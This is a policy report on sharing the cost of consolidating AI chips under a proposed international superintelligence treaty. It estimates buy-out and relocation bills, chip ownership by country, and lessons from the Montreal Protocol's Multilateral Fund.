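# International funds to share the cost of consolidating AI chips: lessons from the Montreal Protocol and Nunn–Lugar

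## What is compute consolidation, and why might it need an international fund?

Compute consolidation is a proposed arms-control measure for artificial intelligence (AI). Participating states would bring their AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor how operators use them. The chips might or might not change owners. AI chips are processors built mainly to train or run AI models, such as the graphics processors in large data centers, and compute is the computing capacity they supply.

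No treaty yet requires consolidation, but researchers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, have drafted agreements that would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, released a detailed example in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), called the MIRI draft agreement below, has fifteen articles with commentary on each.

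Consolidation would cost chip owners money, and an international fund could divide that cost among states. No such fund exists. One may be worth considering because each state would consolidate the chips on its own territory, at the expense of owners there, while the protection would extend to every country. A government with few chips and little fear of superintelligence may see no reason to impose that loss on its universities and companies unless someone else helps to pay.

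### Why treaty designers focus on chips

An AI model depends on data, algorithms and compute. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, frontier models need huge amounts of compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are also physical installations, so outsiders can monitor them more easily than datasets or algorithms.

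The supply chain is narrow as well. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced logic chips inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. China's emerging supply chain makes production harder to monitor, though Scher and colleagues still think monitoring is feasible.

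Monitoring factories would catch only new chips. Consolidation is needed for the chips that already exist, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Inspectors cannot reliably check today's chips from a distance. An owner could decline a firmware update that reported the chip's location, and a competent state could probably defeat current chips' security features. Inspectors therefore need physical access, which is practical only if the chips are at a small number of sites. Scher and colleagues call consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the existing chips.

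That judgment could become outdated. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that hold up against a state cheating in secret. Inspectors could then monitor chips wherever they were, and a fund for consolidation might be needed only temporarily.

The idea of restricting where chips can be kept predates the MIRI draft agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty that would allow data-center-quality chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in time-limited transit between them.

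### How the MIRI draft agreement would consolidate chips

The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would run the agreement together with a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that coordinates monitoring.

Treaty designers compare chips of different designs by counting in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-center processor that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The obligation to consolidate applies to any covered chip cluster, a set of chips with either more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added the memory rule to prevent illicit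 distributed training. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify as a covered chip cluster.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, that is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab, so the smallest owners covered by the treaty would be academic groups and young companies. Scher and colleagues set this threshold partly by working back from the training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A lower threshold would cover more clusters, but small ones are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

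Article V gives each party 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and send the CTB a register of them. The register must include the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. From then on, the party must update the register at least every 90 days, and nobody may transfer AI chips without 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval.

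An owner's obligations depend on the size of the cluster. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where it is, under private ownership, once it has tamper-evident equipment, physical security and inspectors on site. If inspectors cannot secure or monitor the building, the chips have to move. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents move into shared facilities, and their owners keep using them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues give no rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000, so anyone estimating the cost of the moves would have to assume one.

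Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the CTB certifies that they have been destroyed. Owners may not destroy them unsupervised, and may not salvage or resell the parts without authorization.

The draft is inconsistent about timing. Article V allows 120 days for all the work, while Appendix D phases it by cluster size and gives the smallest clusters two years. Under the appendix, a fund could spread payments to small owners over many months, but under Article V it would need the money almost at once. The table lists the phased timetable alongside the training times and the value that Scher and colleagues assign to compensation programs as a tool for domestic consolidation.

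| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline in Appendix D | What happens to the chips | Value of compensation programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Day 1 | Stay, under monitoring | None listed |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Stay, under monitoring | None listed |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | No clear rule | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Move to a shared facility | Very useful |
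| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Move to a shared facility | Very useful |
| 1 | 32 years | None | Stay, unmonitored | None listed |

The vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few large facilities. Most of the world's compute would therefore stay where it is under this plan, and most removals would involve small owners.

### What a chip owner could lose

Owners keep title to their chips, so a fund might have to cover more than buy-outs, in which a government pays a chip's value and the owner gives it up. Owners who keep their chips could have to pay to move or retrofit them, lose income from uses that the treaty prohibits, and get less for them on resale. These losses fall on different people, and some are much easier to measure than others.

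Moving costs are the most straightforward. A university lab would pay for transport supervised by inspectors and for space in another facility. Scher and colleagues expect that the receiving facilities may need more capacity, which someone would have to build. Large operators would pay for retrofits instead. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme that depends on building special-purpose verification hardware and installing it in data centers. They think data-center AI could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI's governance team, proposes a system that operators could retrofit quickly to existing sites.

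Downtime during a move or retrofit is also a cost, possibly a large one. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. This is only a rough guide, because a late opening differs from an interruption at a running site. Spread evenly over the year, the loss comes to about $10 million a week, enough that a fund would need rules on whether to cover lost operating time.

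Lost income is harder to estimate. Under the draft, owners could still run existing models for customers and do smaller training runs, but training above 10²⁴ operations would stop. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much. An owner who rents out chips for running existing models might lose little, while one who built a cluster to train frontier models would lose the cluster's main use. The CTB could also cap the speed of the chips or of the links between them, which would reduce how much permitted work the chips could do.

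In the worst case, a chip earns nothing. Article VII requires operators to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and to keep it off until inspectors can. Scher and colleagues expect that verification would at first need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better technology arrives. They also put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years. An owner whose chips stayed off for two or three years would still own them, but the chips would have lost most of their value. A fund that paid only for confiscated chips would not compensate this owner.

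The owner and the user of AI chips are often different companies, which complicates any payment for lost income. The research group Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, sometimes counted together with Oracle, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading AI developers mainly rent. If a developer had signed a long lease for training capacity, a ban on training could leave it paying rent for chips it could no longer use as planned, while the owner's income continued. Compensation paid to the owner would then go to the wrong company.

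An owner could lose the chip itself in several ways under the MIRI draft agreement. A government might buy it, or the CTB might supervise its destruction once it broke. A state that withdrew from the treaty would have to send its covered clusters abroad into approved custody or render them permanently inoperable, even if their private owners objected. The Executive Council could also require a state that violated the rules to give up hardware. Payment clearly makes sense for a voluntary sale, but much less for a penalty. Withdrawal falls between these cases, because the state decides to leave but private owners bear the consequences.

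The treaty could either lower the resale value of chips or help preserve it. Article VI would shrink the pool of buyers by putting every sale under CTB control, with a presumption of approval between parties and a presumption of denial for buyers outside the treaty. But it also lets the Executive Council cap the production of new chips, and Article VIII restricts research into more efficient designs. Used chips lose value largely because better ones replace them, so old H100s might hold their price for longer if better ones stopped arriving. Scher and colleagues don't estimate which effect would be larger, and a fund that promised to cover lost resale value would have trouble calculating what it owed.

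### What the draft provides for payment

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but none of its fifteen articles covers compensation for chip owners. The commentary mentions compensation in two places.

In Appendix D, Scher and colleagues describe storage and compensation programs. Governments could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities, or owners could house their chips there while keeping control of them, with inducements such as subsidized electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Scher and colleagues think such programs could account for a large fraction of the domestic consolidation effort. They do not name the governments that would pay, but since the paragraph concerns domestic consolidation, presumably each government would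 deal with chip owners in its own country.

According to the notes on Article V, the United States could centralize chips under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. That would give American owners a claim on the American government, but it would give nothing to owners in Brazil or Kenya. It is also unclear whether the clause would cover an owner who keeps the chip but loses only some of its uses.

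Article III does provide for shared money, but for the coalition's "regular budget", which members of the Executive Council fund through assessed contributions on a scale the Council decides. At first, then, the United States and China would pay for that whole budget. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread the regular budget across all parties, using a scale derived from the one that divides the UN's costs, with a floor and a ceiling. It also invited voluntary contributions for safety research and for capacity-building in member states. Neither version has a clause on compensation for chips.

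The Executive Council adopts the budget, so it could presumably add compensation to it. Who paid would then depend on which version applied. Under the 2025 report, the United States and China would buy out or reimburse chip owners everywhere, at least until other states joined the Council. Under the website version, every party would contribute, including states with hardly any chips. If the Council did not add compensation to the budget, each state would either compensate its own owners or leave them with the loss.

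Scher and colleagues offer reluctant states mostly in-kind inducements. Only countries inside the agreement could own AI chips, and they would use them under supervision. Joining might also bring security benefits, and states that still refused could face sanctions. Scher drew a parallel with nuclear power in a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describing peaceful nuclear energy as "sort of compensation" to the countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An appendix to the draft also mentions "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let countries benefit from AI without the cost of independent programs. This is the closest the draft comes to a common fund, and it does not develop the idea.

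Access to chips is a benefit, but it does little for the people who bear the cost of consolidation. A university that has lost the use of its cluster gains nothing when its government wins the right to import more chips. Access is also least valuable to countries that don't plan to build data centers.

### Other proposals

Very little research directly addresses how states might share this cost, and no detailed scheme appears to exist. Most related work is about finding and verifying chips. Where it mentions paying owners, it treats this as a domestic policy matter.

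Before the draft, Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had proposed tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and startups that house their chips in large data centers. It also suggested that governments could build compute facilities cheap enough that such institutions would not need their own chips. Access to these facilities would be a useful alternative to cash because it replaces the service the owner loses, but it would come from the owner's own government rather than an international fund.

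Another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), combines a registry of advanced chips with an agreement that forbids members from using them for excessively risky training. The incentive to join is again access, since countries that stay out would find it harder to obtain the most advanced chips.

Interest in controlling the location of AI chips grew in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Its recommended course, Plan A, would regulate AI chips so that both governments know where all of them are, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to critics who called this a global panopticon. A reader's post on LessWrong, *5 Plan A scenarios*, describes the plan as centralizing compute in specific countries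 that are not parties to the deal. Consolidation abroad would add to the cost-sharing problem, because chips would leave their owners' jurisdiction and the host countries would probably want something in return for the land, electricity and risk.

MIRI's governance team has continued to publish on its draft, but the titles on its blog up to September 2026 concern training thresholds, covert projects, countries outside the agreement and verification technology. None mentions who pays. Governments had given the team little reason to address that question. MIRI's June post *Announcing* (2026) quotes US Senator Bernie Sanders telling a forum that countries had not come together on an AI treaty and that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat". Sanders was pressing for action, which gave him a motive to stress inaction, and he was speaking mainly about Congress. Still,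 officials have little reason to negotiate compensation before they negotiate the obligation that would make it necessary.

Two older programs offer more guidance. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, pays developing countries' agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying minus any savings. Under the Nunn–Lugar program, which began in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet states. Scher and colleagues cite both for other reasons: the Montreal Protocol as an example of Congress changing domestic law to honor a treaty, and Nunn–Lugar as the origin of a center that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

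## How large could the bill be, and whose owners would receive the money?

The bill depends mostly on what happens to the chips under a treaty. At the end of 2025, moving small clusters into shared facilities and retrofitting the large sites might have cost about $20 billion. Buying out only the small clusters might have cost $16 billion, and buying every AI chip in the world about $500 billion. These are illustrative calculations, because nobody appears to have published an estimate of what consolidation would cost, and some of the inputs are little better than guesses. In a full buy-out, most of the money would go to American companies, including some for chips they own in other countries.

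### How much compute exists

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running, assuming a chip starts running a quarter after it is sold. The larger number is the better basis for estimating the bill, since the MIRI draft agreement would also cover chips that owners had not yet installed.

The estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five large designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Most of its uncertainty intervals span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, while the MIRI draft agreement uses 16-bit precision. Epoch AI thinks this choice seldom matters.

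According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of 20 million in December 2025 would reach about 52 million by December 2026.

### Where the chips are

Until recently, a common estimate put three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the American arm of the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the United States 75 percent, China 15 percent, the European Union less than 5 percent and everyone else 5 percent. It credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The split probably comes from the dataset of more than 500 known systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which was compiled from public information and so misses unannounced clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data include only verified systems and are therefore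 lower bounds.

Epoch AI published a different kind of estimate in October 2026, based on customs records and data on domestic production. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade statistics can trace where the chips go next. *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. These are shares of deliveries, but they should be close to shares of the present stock because most AI chips sold since 2022 are probably still in service.

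The American share of compute may still be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The report adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips. If a $500 billion fund paid a flat sum per chip, owners in China would therefore receive about $90 billion, compared with about $50 billion if it paid per H100-equivalent.

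Smuggling makes the Chinese share harder to estimate. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, give a much larger total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips across all routes. That is around 1.4 million H100-equivalents at about 1.1 kilowatts each, roughly OpenAI's average at the end of 2025. By comparison, 10 percent of the end-2025 stock is only 2 million. The two numbers can't simply be added, because some of the smuggled chips may have arrived during 2026 and customs data may already capture others.

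### Who owns them

Location and ownership can differ widely in this industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the positions that a country's companies hold in the AI supply chain from the activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four activities on its territory. They add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

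Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. SpaceX's AI division, which owns most of the compute it uses, had about another 3 percent. Together, these six American companies owned about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates from customs data is in the United States. Other American companies, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave, also own compute, so some American-owned chips must be abroad, although the estimates are too imprecise to show how many.

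Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies fairly often build data centers in other countries, while most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. It does not break ownership down by location. In a $500 billion buy-out, $90 billion would pay for chips outside the United States and China. If American companies own half of that compute, $45 billion would go to American shareholders. A fund intended to help poorer countries by paying for every chip located there could end up compensating some of the richest companies in the world.

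Parties other than the legal owner may also have a claim to the money. Technology companies own some data centers jointly with developers or outside investors, and some have pledged their chips as collateral for loans. A lender whose collateral was bought out would presumably want to be paid before the borrower.

Renting would redirect a larger sum. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, almost all of them rented. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the average value used in the full buy-out below, those chips were worth about $73 billion. Nearly all of that would go to the companies that rent them out rather than to OpenAI and Anthropic.

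### The assumptions behind the three bills

All three calculations use the end-2025 stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and a purchase price of $31,250 each, based on MIRI's figure of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. Using one world price is a reasonable simplification. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, finds that hardware makes up most of the cost of AI compute and sells at global prices, so the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent between countries.

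The calculations also depend on how much compute is in small clusters, meaning those with more than 16 but fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. No source gives this number. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 mapped sites held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026. The other 56 percent includes small clusters, but also many large sites that Epoch AI has not mapped. The bills are based on the assumption that small clusters hold 5 percent of global AI compute, or 1 million H100-equivalents. That is less than Epoch AI's figure of 1.475 million for the largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

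The other 19 million H100-equivalents stay where they are and are monitored, including those in clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, for which the MIRI draft agreement has no rule. The calculations do not subtract clusters too small for the treaty to cover, so the totals are slightly too high.

### Bill A: move the small clusters and retrofit the large sites

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
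|---|---|---|
| Transport, insurance and inspection for small clusters | 1 million × $1,000 | $1.0 billion |
| New space for half of the moved chips | 500,000 × $18,750 | $9.4 billion |
| Monitoring equipment at large sites | 19 million × $31,250 × 1% | $5.9 billion |
| Two weeks offline at large sites | 21 gigawatts × $10 million per 100 megawatts per week × 2 | $4.2 billion |
| Total | | $20.5 billion |

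The $1,000 for moving each H100-equivalent is an assumption, equal to $8,000 for a standard eight-chip server. The cost of new space is based on Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which serves Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that it cost $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. Subtracting the chip leaves $18,750 for the building, power supply and other equipment. This figure is rough because Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own chips and may pay less for them than an outside buyer would pay Nvidia. Meta's Prometheus site, at $18 billion for about 691 megawatts according to TechSpot, cost about a fifth less per megawatt than New Carlisle.

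The retrofitting cost of 1 percent of the purchase price is a guess, because the verification equipment researchers have proposed has no market price yet. The downtime rate comes from the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for late openings. The 21 gigawatts is what 19 million H100-equivalents would draw at OpenAI's average power use.

The total depends heavily on these guesses. If all the moved chips fit into existing buildings, retrofits cost half a percent and no large site loses working time, the bill falls to about $4 billion. If every moved chip needs new space, retrofits cost 5 percent and sites lose eight weeks, it rises to about $66 billion. A long shutdown of unverifiable hardware would cost more, about $105 billion on the Carnegie figure if every large site were offline for a full year.

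About half of the central total would go to the owners of large sites, mostly American cloud companies. The rest would pay for moving and housing small clusters, so most of it would go to the builders of shared facilities. Universities and startups would receive very little cash, but they would get a service in return for the disruption.

### Bill B: buy out only the small clusters

Small owners probably buy the newest chips later and keep them longer than cloud companies do. If their chips average two and a half years old and lose value evenly over five years, they are worth half their purchase price. The buy-out then costs 1 million × $31,250 × 50 percent, or $15.6 billion.

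That is more than the $10.4 billion that Bill A allows for moving the same chips. Buying becomes cheaper than moving if more than about 78 percent of the moved chips need new space. In places with no large data center nearby, a government might do better to buy the chips and destroy them. It would still have to pay to monitor its large sites, which adds about $10 billion worldwide in the central case.

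The 50 percent figure is doubtful because chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes demand as continuing to outstrip supply, so a used chip might sell for more than its age suggests. At the full purchase price, Bill B would double to $31 billion. The share of compute in small clusters affects the bill even more. Each additional percentage point adds $3.1 billion, and if the whole unmapped 56 percent were in small clusters, the bill would be $175 billion, an upper limit that is surely far too high.

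Under Bill B, universities, startups and other small owners would receive the money, but their nationalities are unknown. Epoch AI's ownership data put a significant minority of compute under "Other", without dividing it by country or cluster size. Small clusters are probably spread more evenly around the world than compute as a whole, because a university can afford one in a country where no company would build a large data center.

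### Bill C: buy out the whole stock

The stock is young because it is growing fast. If compute grows 2.6-fold every year, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old and the average age is about one year. A chip that loses its value evenly over five years loses a fifth of it in the first year, so the whole stock would cost 20 million × $31,250 × 80 percent, or $500 billion.

Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about chip sales alone, the bill could be anywhere from about $330 billion to $750 billion. The estimate also leaves out most of the rest of the data centers. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the complete sites would have cost about $1 trillion to build, and a data center without chips has few other uses. Bill C would not cover the value the data centers lost or the profits their owners expected.

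Chips in the United States would account for about $360 billion of the $500 billion, those in China for $50 billion and those in all other countries for $90 billion. The five largest American cloud companies alone would receive about $355 billion. Many governments would object to paying any part of that, however countries shared the cost.

### What changes within a year

Delay makes a full buy-out much more expensive. By December 2026 the 20 million H100-equivalents from the first calculation are a year older and worth 60 percent of their purchase price, so their value falls from $500 billion to $375 billion. But owners have bought about 32 million more by then.

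The newer chips must have cost less per unit of compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected capital spending of $770 billion for the large cloud companies in 2026. If they bought 71 percent of the new compute at $31,250 per H100-equivalent, they would have spent $710 billion on chips, leaving only $60 billion for everything else, including buildings. A price 30 percent lower, about $21,900, would bring their chip spending down to about $500 billion, which is more plausible. At that price, and after losing a tenth of their value, the 32 million new H100-equivalents are worth about $630 billion. The bill for the whole stock comes to about $1 trillion, twice the total of a year earlier.

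Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, which Epoch AI reports have begun shipping, may push prices down further. But even if all the chips added in 2026 had cost half as much as those of 2025, Bill C would still have grown, to about $825 billion. Only a stop to new purchases would reverse the trend. If a treaty had frozen the stock at the end of 2025, the stock's value would have fallen by about $125 billion over the following year on these assumptions, unless the freeze made old chips scarcer and more expensive.

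For small clusters, it is less certain whether the bill will rise or fall. If small owners bought nothing in 2026, the aging of their chips would cut Bill B from $15.6 billion to $9.4 billion. If they kept pace with the market, it would rise to about $41 billion. Compute is probably concentrating, which makes the lower end more likely. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

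Bill A would grow in either case, to between $33 billion and $49 billion. Aging hardly reduces it, since an old server costs as much to move as a new one. Monitoring equipment would cost about $13 billion at the same 1 percent rate, and two weeks offline would cost a little under $10 billion, assuming new chips use as little power per unit of compute as those at Colossus 2.

### Compared with the Multilateral Fund

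The Multilateral Fund has a budget of $965 million for the three years from 2024 to 2026.

| Bill | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End-2025 bill as a multiple of the Fund's three-year budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: move small clusters, retrofit large sites | $20 billion | $33–49 billion | 21 |
| B: buy out small clusters | $16 billion | $9–41 billion | 16 |
| C: buy out the whole stock | $500 billion | $1,000 billion | 518 |

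A fund on the Montreal model would be far too small to pay Bill A, B or C, but Bills A and B include chips in the United States and China, whose governments could pay the owners in their own countries. If small clusters are distributed across countries in the same way as total compute, about 18 percent of them are outside those two countries, and buying those out would have cost about $2.8 billion at the end of 2025. That is roughly three times the Multilateral Fund's three-year budget. The true figure is probably higher, because small clusters are likely to be more widely spread than large ones.

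## What does the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pay for?

The Multilateral Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries by the end of 2025, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Most of the money has helped factories switch away from the chemicals that the treaty restricts. At least 12 percent has paid companies to stop making those chemicals, which is the closest precedent for buying out the owners of AI chips.

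### Why the treaty needed a fund

The 1987 Protocol first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Governments later added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone destroyers that had replaced many CFCs. Since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the treaty has also restricted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. Each restriction required companies to give up equipment that still worked.

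Developing countries make the same cuts on a later timetable. A developing country qualifies for the later timetable under Article 5 of the treaty if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person a year. OzonAction's *Protecting our Atmosphere for Generations to Come* (2012) counted 148 Article 5 countries among the treaty's 197 parties. Their grace period for CFCs ended in 1999, three years after developed countries stopped producing CFCs for most uses.

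China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, despite the extra time it offered. Both expected a large increase in refrigeration, and industrial countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. If China and India had stayed out, growth in Asia could have cancelled much of what the other parties achieved. In 1990 the parties amended the Protocol to create the Fund, and kept the Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

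Article 10 of the amended treaty requires a financial mechanism that meets "all agreed incremental costs" of the developing countries covered by Article 5. Under Article 5, these countries' ability to comply depends on that money and on access to new technology. A country that does not receive enough help can notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have considered the case. The treaty therefore legally links developing countries' obligations to the aid it promises them. The word "agreed" limits what donors must pay, because the Fund owes only what its governing committee has accepted as a cost of compliance.

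### What counts as an incremental cost

Incremental costs exclude anything a company would have spent without the treaty. If a refrigerator maker has to replace a production line early, the new line is a cost of compliance. But if the new line is also faster than the old one, part of its price is an ordinary business investment.

In 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a list of costs that the Multilateral Fund can pay. The table summarizes this list, which the UN Environment Programme published as *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*.

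| Activity | Costs the Fund may meet |
|---|---|
| Making substitutes | Converting plants or building equivalent new ones, patents and royalties, retraining, research to adapt technology, net operating costs, imports of substitutes |
| Ending production without replacing it | Early retirement or enforced idleness of the plant |
| Using the chemicals in manufacturing | Converting equipment, patents, retraining, research and development, operating costs |
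| Using finished equipment | Early modification or replacement, collection and recycling of the chemicals, destruction where cost-effective, technical assistance |

The second row matters most for AI chips. The Fund can pay the owner of a plant that the treaty has made useless, even if the owner keeps the plant. An owner of AI chips who had to leave them off because inspectors could not verify their use would suffer a similar loss. The Fund pays for early retirement only where no converted or new plant replaces the lost capacity, so an owner cannot collect for both the old plant and its replacement.

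Four general principles limit the payments. Projects should use the most cost-effective option, taking the country's industrial strategy into account. Reviewers must check that no cost is counted twice and consider savings case by case. The money is meant to encourage early action, so the Fund's governing committee sets a time limit for payments in each sector. The Fund covers recurring costs, such as more expensive raw materials, only during a transition period.

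The list is open-ended, and the Fund now pays for more than the 1992 categories. In July 2026 it approved $21.9 million for a project in Thailand and $22.3 million for a joint project in Colombia, Ghana and Jordan, both of which lend money for energy-efficient cooling. As borrowers repay, the projects can make new loans, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The lenders must return the money to the Fund after eight years. A loan suits an investment that lowers electricity bills but would be little use to an owner whose plant has closed.

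### From application to payment

Suppose a company in an Article 5 country uses 40 tonnes of HFCs a year to make commercial refrigerators. Before the company can get money from the Fund, its government must prepare a national plan for cutting HFCs that covers the company and the country's other users. The government must also commit to at least the first 10 percent reduction without asking for more money for that step.

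The World Bank, UNEP, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) prepare and run most projects, and donor governments run some. Since 1991 the Fund has approved about $3.83 billion for projects and another $450 million for the agencies' support costs, or nearly 12 cents per project dollar, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025).

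The Fund's secretariat then reviews the proposal, and the Executive Committee, which governs the Fund, decides whether to approve it. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund* gives seven seats to Article 5 countries and seven to the other parties. The two groups take turns chairing the committee. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. If all 14 members vote, ten must be in favor, including at least four donors and four recipients.

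The Committee limits its grants with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will pay for each kilogram of chemical that a company stops using. For commercial refrigeration, the current threshold is $16.50 per kilogram of HFCs, including up to $5.50 for higher operating costs. The table applies those rates to the refrigerator maker, using equipment costs invented for the example.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
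|---|---|---|
| New equipment, safety systems and training | Assumed | $530,000 |
| Upgrade the company would have bought anyway | Assumed | –$50,000 |
| Higher operating costs | 40,000 kg × $5.50 | $220,000 |
| Incremental cost | | $700,000 |
| Maximum grant | 40,000 kg × $16.50 | $660,000 |
| Grant | Lower of the two totals | $660,000 |

The company has to pay the remaining $40,000 itself. If the conversion had cost $600,000, the company would have received $600,000. The Fund therefore covers actual costs up to the threshold, and a company with low costs does not profit.

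Smaller companies can receive more per kilogram because they spread the cost of new equipment over less output. For a commercial refrigerator maker that uses 15 tonnes or less, the limit is 32 percent higher. A company using 12 tonnes could receive up to $261,360.

The Fund pays a country in instalments, called tranches. Before each new tranche, the government must report what it did with the last one and submit a plan for the next. Many requests come with independent checks of national consumption or production. In December 2024, for example, the Committee considered a verification report on China's 2023 HCFC production at the same meeting as China's request for a third tranche. If a government files late, the Committee can ask the secretariat to write to it, and the payment is delayed.

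The Committee can also change a project or take back unspent money after the equipment has arrived. Petra Engineering Industries, a Jordanian company, received equipment to make large rooftop air conditioners that use propane instead of HFCs. In December 2024 the Committee invited a proposal for Petra to use the equipment to make propane chillers, at no extra cost to the Fund. In May 2025 it told UNIDO to return the project's remaining money.

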